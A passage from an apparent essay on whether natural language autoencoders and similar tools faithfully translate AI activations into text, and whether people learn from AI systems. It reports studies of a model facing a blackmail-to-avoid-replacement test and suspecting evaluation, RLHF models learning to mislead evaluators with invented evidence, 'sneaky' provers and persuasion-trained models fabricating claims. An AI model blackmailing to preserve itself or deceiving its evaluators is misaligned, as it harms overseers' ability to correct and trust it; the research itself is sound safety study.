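Šekrst and Geld explain how testimony works with the example of someone who says that coriander tastes like soap to them. Listeners believe this although they cannot check it, and they have good grounds to, because people are generally reliable about how food tastes to them. If the speaker adds that this is why they left the restaurant early, listeners have less reason to believe it, because people are often wrong about causes. A verbaliser has no comparable record of being right about what activations do.

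Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will treat the method's output as testimony anyway. Anthropic announced the method under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and wrote that it "does speak for itself". One news site reported that AI's inner monologue had come to light. Šekrst and Geld imagine a regulator who takes such text as a confession, or the lack of an incriminating passage as proof of innocence.

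One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results shows why the absence of a passage from an NLA text proves little. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA texts mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's responses did. One reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, which could run to thousands. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement of suspicion did not mention it. A regulator who relied on the NLA text would have missed a suspicion that the model had stated in the transcript.

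### A source of hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of the objection. They warn that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be related in meaning to the activation. They also describe the verbaliser as a black box that could infer things the activation doesn't encode, and note that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text. Anthropic's announcement refers to thoughts, but it also says that the descriptions can be wrong and that its researchers look for recurring themes and seek independent support. The worry about testimony therefore applies more to how other people may use the method than to how its inventors use it.

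The best defence of readable translations is that they can supply useful hypotheses without being reliable. Police can act on an anonymous tip without trusting the caller, provided they treat it as a reason to search and not as proof. Similarly, in the case of the Russian replies, the training examples that researchers found would have been faulty even if every sentence of the NLA text had been made up. This defence is good wherever a hypothesis leads to something that people can inspect.

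Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing in the cases where auditors most need the tool. If a model is hiding a goal, there may be no document that reveals it. In Anthropic's auditing test, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the motive themselves. The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents behind the motive. It may have drawn on this knowledge as well as on the activation. An auditor looking for a clue might not care where the information came from, but the source matters if the text is supposed to explain the activation.

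Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a verbaliser may be more honest than the model it describes. Its training rewards a full account of the activation, so it might reveal what a deceptive model would conceal if asked directly. That would be an advantage, but Šekrst and Geld answer that even a full account need only identify the state. They add that the people Nisbett and Wilson studied were also sincere, so honesty would not guarantee correct claims about causes.

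Proponents of this view would keep the method but add safeguards. They propose that researchers test a sample of the characterising clauses by changing the model's internal state. Characterising clauses should be presented separately from identifying ones and labelled as hypotheses until they pass. The more harm a mistake could do, the stronger the evidence should be. Researchers should also publish the error rate for claims that people can check, and assume that the rate is at least as high for claims that people can't check.

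Testing could take fairly little effort, because researchers could edit a characterising clause and use the edit to steer the model, as in the rhyme about the rabbit. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score was never evidence for the clause.

This proposal is sensible, but Šekrst and Geld themselves raise an objection to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran much the same test when they changed "reward" to "penalty" and Opus 4.6 began to give odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld caution that the added vector carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may have responded as if its prompt had mentioned a penalty for even numbers. The original state could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would have had the same effect in each case. The test can therefore count against a false characterisation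 of the state, but several different characterisations may pass it. Further interventions could narrow them down if they predict different behaviour.

The objection holds in part, because a reconstruction score does not by itself support claims about what an activation is for. Such claims could be false without lowering the score, though the argument does not show that they usually are. This matters most for unfamiliar concepts, which are harder to test by intervention than Texas was. For one of AlphaZero's new concepts, an identifying clause might be "positions in which White should provoke the pawn on h7". A grandmaster can already see this from the example positions. The useful part of a translation would be the characterising clause, which explains what provoking the pawn achieves and when it is worth the time, but the score could leave that clause unchecked.

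## Does recovering an activation show that its description is true?

NLA researchers and their critics agree that a false clause can leave the reconstruction score unchanged, but they disagree about how much this matters in practice. Experiments can help settle this for claims that people can check, most of which are about the text the model was reading.

### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. They had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into separate claims and check them against the document. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the theme of a passage were true more often than claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the subject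 right but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned.

The researchers found two signs that a claim may be true. First, true claims recurred more often than false ones in the descriptions of the preceding tokens, so the researchers give more weight to claims that recur. This is sensible, but the same verbaliser writes all of these descriptions from similar activations, so a misreading could recur too. Second, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. This difference was too noisy in single passages to show which claims were false.

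Deleting a false claim that fit the passage's topic also harmed reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. This may partly explain why false details persist. The wrong king's name still helps the reconstructor recover an activation about the Joseon dynasty, so training for a higher reconstruction score is unlikely to remove it.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the NLA, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims in its descriptions. The descriptions were still informative, since a language model given only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. For example, one text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of someone with the stage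 name Jonn Hart. An NLA description conveyed that the passage was about a real name, but incorrectly gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

These percentages are higher than the share of claims that are false, because they also count claims that the text neither confirms nor contradicts. Those could include a correct statement about what the model was going to write next. Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs, in which unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. In the Claude models the rate stayed flat, and the difference may be due to the different models, judges and definitions. Neither group found the decline that one would expect if better reconstruction required truer text.

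### One activation in a thousand

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), Chalnev independently developed a very similar method for Qwen3-8B. When Chalnev compared each reconstruction with a pool of 1,000 activations, the nearest match was the right one 95.7% of the time.

One might expect a description that specific to contain the answers to simple questions about the text. Chalnev had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same activations.

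| What the question asks about | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Whether a news story is about sport | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes did better in every comparison, but they had an advantage because each was trained to answer one question, while the descriptions had to cover all of them. The result for language was initially no better than guessing, but it rose to 78.5% after Chalnev added texts in other languages to the training data.

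The table shows that the descriptions omit information, and an arithmetic test shows that they also contain false information. Chalnev gave the source system unfinished calculations such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation just before the answer. When the answer had two digits, a linear probe could read the first one from the activation every time. The descriptions never contained the right answer and mostly gave numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the calculation. They had the right first digit 52% of the time, but some of this is probably luck, because three of those four numbers begin with 1.

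A description can be wrong about many details and still pick out one activation in a thousand, because the reconstructor only needs it to fit the right activation better than it fits the others. In one word problem, Alice gives apples to Bob. The description at that point was about Sarah giving away marbles. The name and the objects are wrong, but few of 999 unrelated texts will involve a girl giving away countable things.

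In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (2026), Michael Zhang and Alex Turner replaced the summaries in an NLA's warm start with entirely implausible statements. After training, the NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as NLAs with a normal warm start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. So an NLA can get a high reconstruction score without producing plausible text, let alone true text. NLAs that start from sensible summaries produce much more plausible text, but a good deal of that plausibility seems to come from the summaries rather than from training on the score.

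### Changing one claim

Dingeto tested individual claims in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test begins with a score for the whole description:

score = (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀),

where *s* is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the real activation (1 if they point in the same direction), and *s*₀ is the average similarity to activations that the text does not describe. The next step is to replace one claim with a false alternative and see how far the score falls. Suppose *s*₀ is 0.50 and *s* is 0.92, which gives a score of 0.84. If changing "red" to "green" lowers *s* to 0.91, the score becomes 0.82. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold.

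The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but with a threshold of 0.05, only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. This is a lower bound, because the method is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A rough correction for this would raise the figure to only about 7.5%. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general subject, so the verbaliser may often have had no detail to read and supplied one anyway.

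Denamganaï ran a related test on a released NLA for the same model, distinguishing identification from discrimination. Identification means matching a description to its activation rather than to others. Discrimination means telling a true description of an activation from a false description of the same activation. The test scored each description by how closely the NLA's own reconstructor could rebuild the real activation from it. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with one claim changed in only 60.2% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, which may be no better than chance.

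The description of one conversation said that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and a false version replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Such changes added an average of 0.06 degrees to the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation. Light rewording that kept every claim intact added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, and a description of a different conversation added 23.86 degrees.

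A weakness of this experiment is that Denamganaï had to assume the NLA's original description was true. Lek and colleagues report that 93% of the claims in the released NLA for this model lack support in the text. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" only replaced one error with another, and even a perfect judge could not have chosen correctly. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor can detect truth. If it does, the reason would be that original descriptions were false, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on them.

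Dingeto also looked for private codes between verbaliser and reconstructor, using small models trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation is known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. This wording was working as a signal between the pair, since a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser mostly ignored it but still responded to true claims.

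The released NLAs look better in this respect. Denamganaï reports that when a model that had not trained with the NLA reworded the NLA's descriptions, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would have if the description had been swapped for one from another conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise saw small losses after paraphrasing and translation into French. But these tests detect codes that depend on word choice, not codes made of false statements. If the describing model and the reconstructor used "a red mirror" to signal a blue one, "un miroir rouge" would probably work just as well. Detecting such a code would take an independent reconstructor, as in the template stories.

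### True for the wrong reason

Even a true claim may not have come from the activation. Chalnev points out that a verbaliser given a half-finished calculation might solve the problem itself and report the result as something the source system had computed.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this by training source systems on new facts that the verbalisers lacked, then asking the verbalisers questions that depended on those facts. The verbalisers tended to fail unless the input text alone was enough to answer the question. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (ICML 2026) reports that many apparent successes of activation oracles similarly came from paraphrasing nearby text. Other answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the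 oracles confidently made them up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data helped only modestly.

### What the system was doing

Claims about how a system reached its output require an intervention or some other evidence about the system itself.

*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest interventions, on a network that recognises emotions in faces. The network represents a face as a short list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number stands for one action unit, a small muscle movement such as lowering the brow. The network predicts an emotion from these numbers, and a language model names the units behind the prediction. To test the explanation, the researchers set one unit's number to zero and checked whether the text stopped mentioning that unit.

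That happened only 6% of the time with a freely written explanation. The language model had learned which units usually occur together and with which emotion, so it kept listing them regardless of the numbers. The explanations would have looked reasonable to anyone who knew the subject.

Huynh and colleagues then tied the words to the numbers. Before the language model chooses its next word, they add

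*β* × min(*z* − ½, 0)

to the score for each unit's name, where *z* is that unit's number and *β* is a positive constant. If *z* is at least ½, nothing changes. If *β* were 20 and *z* were 0, the score would fall by 10, which would make the name about 22,000 times less likely relative to the alternatives. With this constraint, the text dropped the removed unit 62% of the time. The rate is below 100% partly because the text can only drop a unit that it mentioned in the first place.

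This remedy requires a separate, named number for every concept in the explanation. An NLA's input is an activation with thousands of unnamed numbers, so we cannot match its words to numbers in the same way.

Bazzani and Mossing found a way to check an NLA's descriptions against a language model's known behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had misled the model. A judge then had to decide from the NLA's description alone whether the model had been misled.

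Scores on this test rose early, as they did on every test, and then stalled. The changes to the NLA that raised most other scores did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If that suggestion is right, claims that a model acted because of some feature of the prompt are among the least trustworthy.

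### Suspecting a test

It is harder to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers can remove a hint to see whether it mattered, but no experiment reveals what the model believed. Asking the model afterwards may give it the idea, and it might also lie.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that ought to raise or lower suspicion, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. For each conversation, they collected descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's replies, and counted the conversation as suspicious if a grading model found suspicion in any of those descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

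On 10 of 16 tests, the method counted more than 5% of conversations as showing the model's suspicion that it was being tested. On seven of those tests, the model never voiced any suspicion. The method also counted two of 50 real coding sessions at Anthropic (4%), but both were about designing tests. So it can mistake a conversation about testing for such suspicion.

Next, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. They had found this direction by comparing activations from a prompt saying that a test was under way with those from a similar prompt that did not. On all six tests they tried, the descriptions expressed more or less suspicion, as expected. But because the researchers had put the idea of a test into the activations, this shows only that the verbaliser can detect the idea when it is there, not that the model had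 arrived at it unaided.

Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts for 11 tests to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate of suspicion fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

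Together, these checks make it likely that the descriptions track something related to suspicion. But they do not rule out the possibility, raised by Šekrst and Geld, that the model may register only how artificial a prompt looks. Researchers could separate suspicion from artificial appearance by using realistic prompts labeled as tests, and artificial-looking prompts that the model has good reason to think are real.

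The checks are also weak evidence of how common suspicion is. One suspicious description out of 50 is enough to flag a conversation, so a 1% error rate per description would flag about 40% of innocent conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The low rate in the coding sessions shows that the real error rate is much smaller, but the share of conversations flagged still depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. They recommend using the rates only to compare one test or condition with another, which seems right.

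### Rewarding truer descriptions

One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing gave their NLA 50 extra training steps that rewarded claims a language model could verify against the source text and penalised false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used this reward throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is rarely false. Even the short version made the NLA less likely to report concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations. The language model could only assess claims about the text, so the reward could improve claims about the reasoning of the model being described only indirectly.

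Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description narrows this down to "east or west". This information is useful, but it does not help a reconstructor that has to give a single guess. If it guesses east, its squared error is 0 when the answer is east and 4 when it is west, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. Ordinary NLA training therefore does not favor the informative description.

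The Flow-NLA method also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and measures how much the description helps it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the description "east or west" is enough for the reconstructor to choose east. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Source system | Ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
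| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as informative as before, so this is a real gain. But most of their claims still lack support. Flow-NLA mainly keeps the descriptions from getting worse during training and does little to correct the errors they start with.

### Reconstructing the text first

When a verbaliser answers a question wrongly, it is hard to tell whether it misread the activation or reasoned badly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps with a method called AVPO. One model tries to reconstruct the source text from the activation without seeing the questions. A second model then answers the questions from the reconstructed text alone. A person can read that text to see where an answer came from.

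Training scores several attempts at each text on whether they support correct answers about its gist and details, and on whether they contain the right names and numbers. The model then learns to prefer the high-scoring attempts. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO reached 62.5% for gist, compared with 45.4% for the best earlier method, and 62.4% for details, compared with 53.1%. These were the largest gains in the study.

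In a test on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, AVPO invented a name for the patient 10% of the time, compared with 87 to 99% for three other verbalisers. It gave the right name only 3% of the time, so the improvement came mostly from leaving names out. The preference training lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, which was no better than answering without any text, and accuracy on age from 49% to 27%. It also made more of the reconstructed texts repetitive.

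An auditor usually has the source text already. AVPO can show which parts of that text an activation has retained, with fewer invented details. But its training rewards only recovering the text, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reveal a plan or suspicion that the text does not contain.

### Changing the source system

The remaining remedies change the source system so that there is less to guess. Dingeto first tried two ways of improving the descriptions. Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims only led it to rearrange its sentences, and training the source system to match its own reconstructions erased information that probes could previously read.

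Dingeto's solution, RECAP, has the source system learn to keep chosen facts readable while it learns to predict text. The training objective is

total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × (error of simple readouts on the chosen facts),

where *w* sets how much the readouts count. In the template stories, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The source system's predictions hardly suffered.

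Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. The chosen facts there were whether particular words had appeared. A new verbaliser stated them correctly 44 to 46% of the time, up from almost never. Probes did much better, so they are useful for checking the verbaliser. Given a true claim and a false one, an independent probe ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When Dingeto made descriptions false while keeping their reconstruction scores high, the probe still ranked true claims higher 95% of the time. Without RECAP, it did no better than chance.

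How much the model's predictions worsen depends on how many facts have to stay readable. With 64 words, the probability the model assigned to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average, which could be noise. With 512 words, it fell by 13 to 18%. The developers also have to choose the facts in advance, so the method can make a claim about a known concept checkable but cannot help with a machine-unique concept that nobody has thought to include.

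A concept bottleneck makes an AI system base its prediction on a few named concepts. To recognise a barn swallow, it might have to use "yellow legs" and "blue wings". Experts usually choose the concepts, but their choices may not suit the task. *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (MIT News, 2026) describes a method that instead uses concepts an image classifier has already learned. A sparse autoencoder picks out the classifier's learned features, and a language model that can process images names each one and marks which pictures contain it. The researchers then train a new module to recognise these concepts, and they make the classifier use only five of them for each prediction.

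The limit of five keeps the explanation short and makes it harder for other information to pass through unnoticed, a problem called information leakage. The method identified birds and skin lesions more accurately than other concept bottlenecks, but less accurately than classifiers without a bottleneck.

An explanation from such a system is more likely to be faithful than an NLA's description, because the prediction depends on the concepts the explanation names. But it is faithful to the altered system, not to the original. The new module learns each concept from the language model's labels. If the original feature responded to a pattern that people have no word for, and the language model labeled it "blue wings", the module would learn to detect blue wings. The altered system would lose the original concept and perhaps some accuracy.

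The work on faces shows a related danger. Training can make a system follow the explanation it is given, but someone still has to know which explanation is right. Huynh and colleagues trained their network to rely on the action units that a diagram of causes linked to each emotion. When they had learned the diagram from unreliable labels, only 24% of the units the network relied on were active in the face, compared with 59% when the diagram was based on established descriptions of each emotion. In a separate test on recognising pain, the same kind of training raised the overlap between the units the network used and those in a standard pain scale from 8% to 57%. But the network became slightly worse at recognising pain, ranking a painful expression above a painless one 79% of the time instead of 83%.

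## Do readers learn, or only feel that they understand?

Readers can be satisfied with a false translation, or learn nothing from one that describes its source system accurately. Professional Go is a good place to look for learning because players have studied with superhuman programs for almost a decade, and databases hold their games from before and after those programs appeared. The rules forbid players to consult a program during a match, so any improvement has to come from what they remember or understand.

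### What the programs taught Go players

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, scored each move by how far it fell short of a strong program's choice:

gap = *V*(program's move) − *V*(player's move),

where *V* is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. If the program gives 56% for its own move and 53% for the player's, the gap is 3 percentage points. They computed this for 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020.

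The gap hardly changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when players could see AlphaGo's moves but could not use the program. It began to shrink after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out. Tools built on such programs let players set up any position and see the promising moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation.

Some South Korean professionals were doing compulsory military service when the programs appeared and had no access to them for at least six months. These players did not improve. Once the programs were available, the other players' gap fell by 0.28 percentage points relative to theirs. When only AlphaGo's moves were public, the relative fall was 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Military service alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo,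 kept pace with their colleagues.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI system's reasoning and not from its actions alone. Their data do not support so strong a conclusion. The tools showed numbers and lines of play but gave no reasons, and they allowed unlimited practice with instant feedback. The two estimates are also uncertain enough that the true effects in the two periods could be similar. The study still sets a standard for translators that work in words, which should teach players more than they can learn by trying out moves on a program that explains nothing.

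Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a larger change in about 750,000 moves by 1,241 professionals. Before the first superhuman program became public in 2017, the players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards they lost about 0.76 points less, a 30% reduction, mainly because they made fewer and smaller blunders. Young players improved the most. This before-and-after comparison may include some improvement that would have happened anyway, which the comparison with conscripts helps to remove.

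### Ideas or memorised moves?

Players could have achieved much of this improvement by memorising openings. Shin and colleagues found it mostly in the first 50 moves, where preparation helps most, and saw none between moves 51 and 140. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves played in a corner. For 15 years, the four most popular sequences together made up 8 to 13% of those played, but this rose to 37% after the programs came out. One sequence that professionals had almost never played soon accounted for 18.7%. Players also spent less time on these sequences and more on the later stages, as one would expect if they had prepared the opening at home.

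The strongest tenth of professionals converged the most. By 2021, ten sequences accounted for 67% of their corner openings, compared with 53% for the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players can work out for themselves why a move is good, which the programs don't explain. But top players may also prepare more thoroughly, so adopting a sequence is poor evidence of understanding it.

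Evidence from new moves points the other way, though not decisively. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), a later study led by Shin, covers 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and counts a move as novel if it had not occurred in earlier games. Novel moves became more common after superhuman programs arrived, and more closely associated with good play. A player who makes a good move that no person has played before is not copying another person, but may have copied the move from a program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises the possibility that people copy solutions from AI systems and then pass them on to each other, and game records alone cannot rule this out.

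Some of the new ideas were also close to the old ones. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) compares the opening moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, first rediscovered the corner sequences people used, then replaced some with its own. Much of what players had to learn was therefore a correction to something they already knew.

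Memorised openings cannot easily explain changes in the middle of the game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how far the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. A program repeatedly adds a stone at random and estimates how the prospects of each group and area change. Two points have a strong link if their prospects tend to change together. The "tension" of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which grows when many parts are strongly linked at once. It is 1 for two groups joined by a link of strength 1, and 2 for three groups all joined to one another by such links.

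Since 2016, professional Go players have played games with more tension than in 2000–2015. Simple habits, such as playing further from the previous move, don't account for this. However, the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause. High tension alone doesn't indicate skill, since beginners' games are full of unsettled fights. Professionals still make more errors as the fights accumulate.

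These results complicate the finding that players did not improve between moves 51 and 140. If professionals now take on harder positions, they could have learned something even though the gap did not change. Researchers could check this by comparing moves from before and after 2017 in positions of equal tension.

A chess player's sense of having learned can differ from what their moves show. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". But *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), which analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players, found steady improvement over four decades and no clear extra gain for the best players from the new neural-network engines. Carlsen may still be right, because a new style need not be a stronger one. Chess players also had superhuman engines for well over a decade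 before AlphaZero, so they may have had less left to learn than Go players did.

### Convincing without being right

Developers often train language models on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the answers. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, now long out of date. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, which they could consult, and ten minutes to judge each program.

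Training the model raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but barely raised the share that were correct. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. They also became more confident in these mistaken judgements. The model learned to invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers. Its programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators thought of.

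In their LessWrong post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary training would do this. They say the training code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the model usually could not know the right answer. The model that supplied the reward didn't see the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward. They reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. Wen and colleagues reply that cutting texts short in this way is common, and that withholding the story imitates human judges who have no time to read it.

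The criticism seriously weakens the claim about ordinary training, but not the finding that people with the full story in front of them accepted more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right. The criticism also makes the experiment more relevant to translation, because a grandmaster who rates explanations of an idea that no person has yet grasped is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't been given the story.

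Newer models show the same tendency when they are rewarded for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded Qwen3 models for changing a simulated listener's beliefs, and neither rewarded nor penalized false claims. With a stubborn listener, the measured shift in belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger model. In arguments based on cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, the number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also invented more claims in conversations about houses and nutrition, which they had not been trained on.

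People may be harder to persuade than simulated listeners. Still, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises a study of 76,977 people, which found that further training and prompting increased models' persuasiveness on political issues far more than making the models larger did. An AI translator may therefore become more convincing without learning more about its subject.

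The reader may contribute to the illusion too. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI tools may produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon deeply when they only have a tool that predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those they can test with the tool. And they may think the tool is objective, although it reflects the standpoints of its makers and those in its data.

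Messeri and Crockett draw on earlier psychology research and report no experiment, so they do not show how common these illusions are among scientists. Evidence from Go partly supports their worry about narrowing, since players converged on a few corner sequences. But those players also made better moves, so narrowing doesn't necessarily mean that people understand less. Go players also regularly find out whether they were right by winning or losing, while a scientist with a satisfying explanation of a protein or a galaxy may wait years for a comparable test.

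### Writing for a weaker checker

Training on approval can reward whatever sounds right. One remedy is to reward solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict from a written solution whether the answer is correct. A larger model, the prover, earns reward when the verifier accepts its solutions, which must be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on solutions of both kinds, and the cycle repeats.

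Suppose the problem is to find what 12 train tickets cost at £7 each, and a solution gives only the total, £84. A small verifier that can't do the multiplication cannot tell this from a sneaky solution that gives only £74. After training on a few such mistakes, it will score answers without steps lower. The helpful prover then gets a higher reward for writing "12 × 7 = 10 × 7 + 2 × 7 = 70 + 14 = 84", because the verifier can check each part.

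Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people who had taken no part in the training and had limited time. As training went on, these people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The method thus produces clearer correct solutions, but also a model that is better at deceiving people.

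Training a prover only for correct answers makes it the most accurate, but its solutions become harder to check. Training it to write solutions that a verifier can check achieves only part of that gain in accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A developer might avoid this trade-off by having one model find the answer and another write it up, provided someone checks that the write-up supports the same answer.

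Training the verifier requires problems with known answers. A chess engine could supply them for recommended plans, but there are no known answers for concepts unique to machines. Also, a pupil who can check every line of a solution may still be unable to solve the next problem.

Readers can sometimes learn from explanations that contain mistakes. In a talk summarised by AIhub, Been Kim described an experiment with a computer game about cooking in a busy kitchen. Some players got only an instruction, such as to chop tomatoes, while others also got the goal, such as making pasta sauce. Errors in the advice did more harm when players got only the instruction. When players received the advice during training, flawed advice with a goal was as useful as perfect advice with a goal.

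A likely reason is that a goal lets the player notice and repair a mistake. Someone told to chop lettuce for the pasta sauce will probably reach for the tomatoes. Stating a goal could therefore help readers when a translation contains false details, as NLA descriptions do. But this works only if the stated goal is right, and reconstruction scores are a weaker check on claims about purpose than on other claims. The players also know what pasta sauce is, whereas a reader new to a machine-unique concept may not be able to tell which detail is wrong.

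### Testing what a reader has understood

The greenhouse network shows what a sound test would need. It opens the vents on bright days and ignores the temperature. Suppose three groups of gardeners practise on the same ordinary days, on which warmth and brightness nearly always go together. One group gets no explanation, one reads that the network responds to brightness, and one reads that it responds to temperature. The two texts are equally long and equally confident. All three groups then predict what the network will do on new days, half of them unusual ones (bright and cold, or dull and warm). These are invented results:

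| Explanation | Ordinary days correct | Unusual days correct | Unusual days correct a month later | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Brightness (true) | 95% | 90% | 75% | 85% |
| Temperature (false) | 95% | 10% | 20% | 85% |

In ordinary cases, the true and false explanations seem equally good, and their readers are equally confident. Asking readers how well they feel they understand, or which explanation they prefer, would not distinguish the two groups. The titled chess players who compared explanations of positions only said which they preferred. Only unusual cases, such as routes 5 and 6 in the hiking example, show that one group has learned something false.

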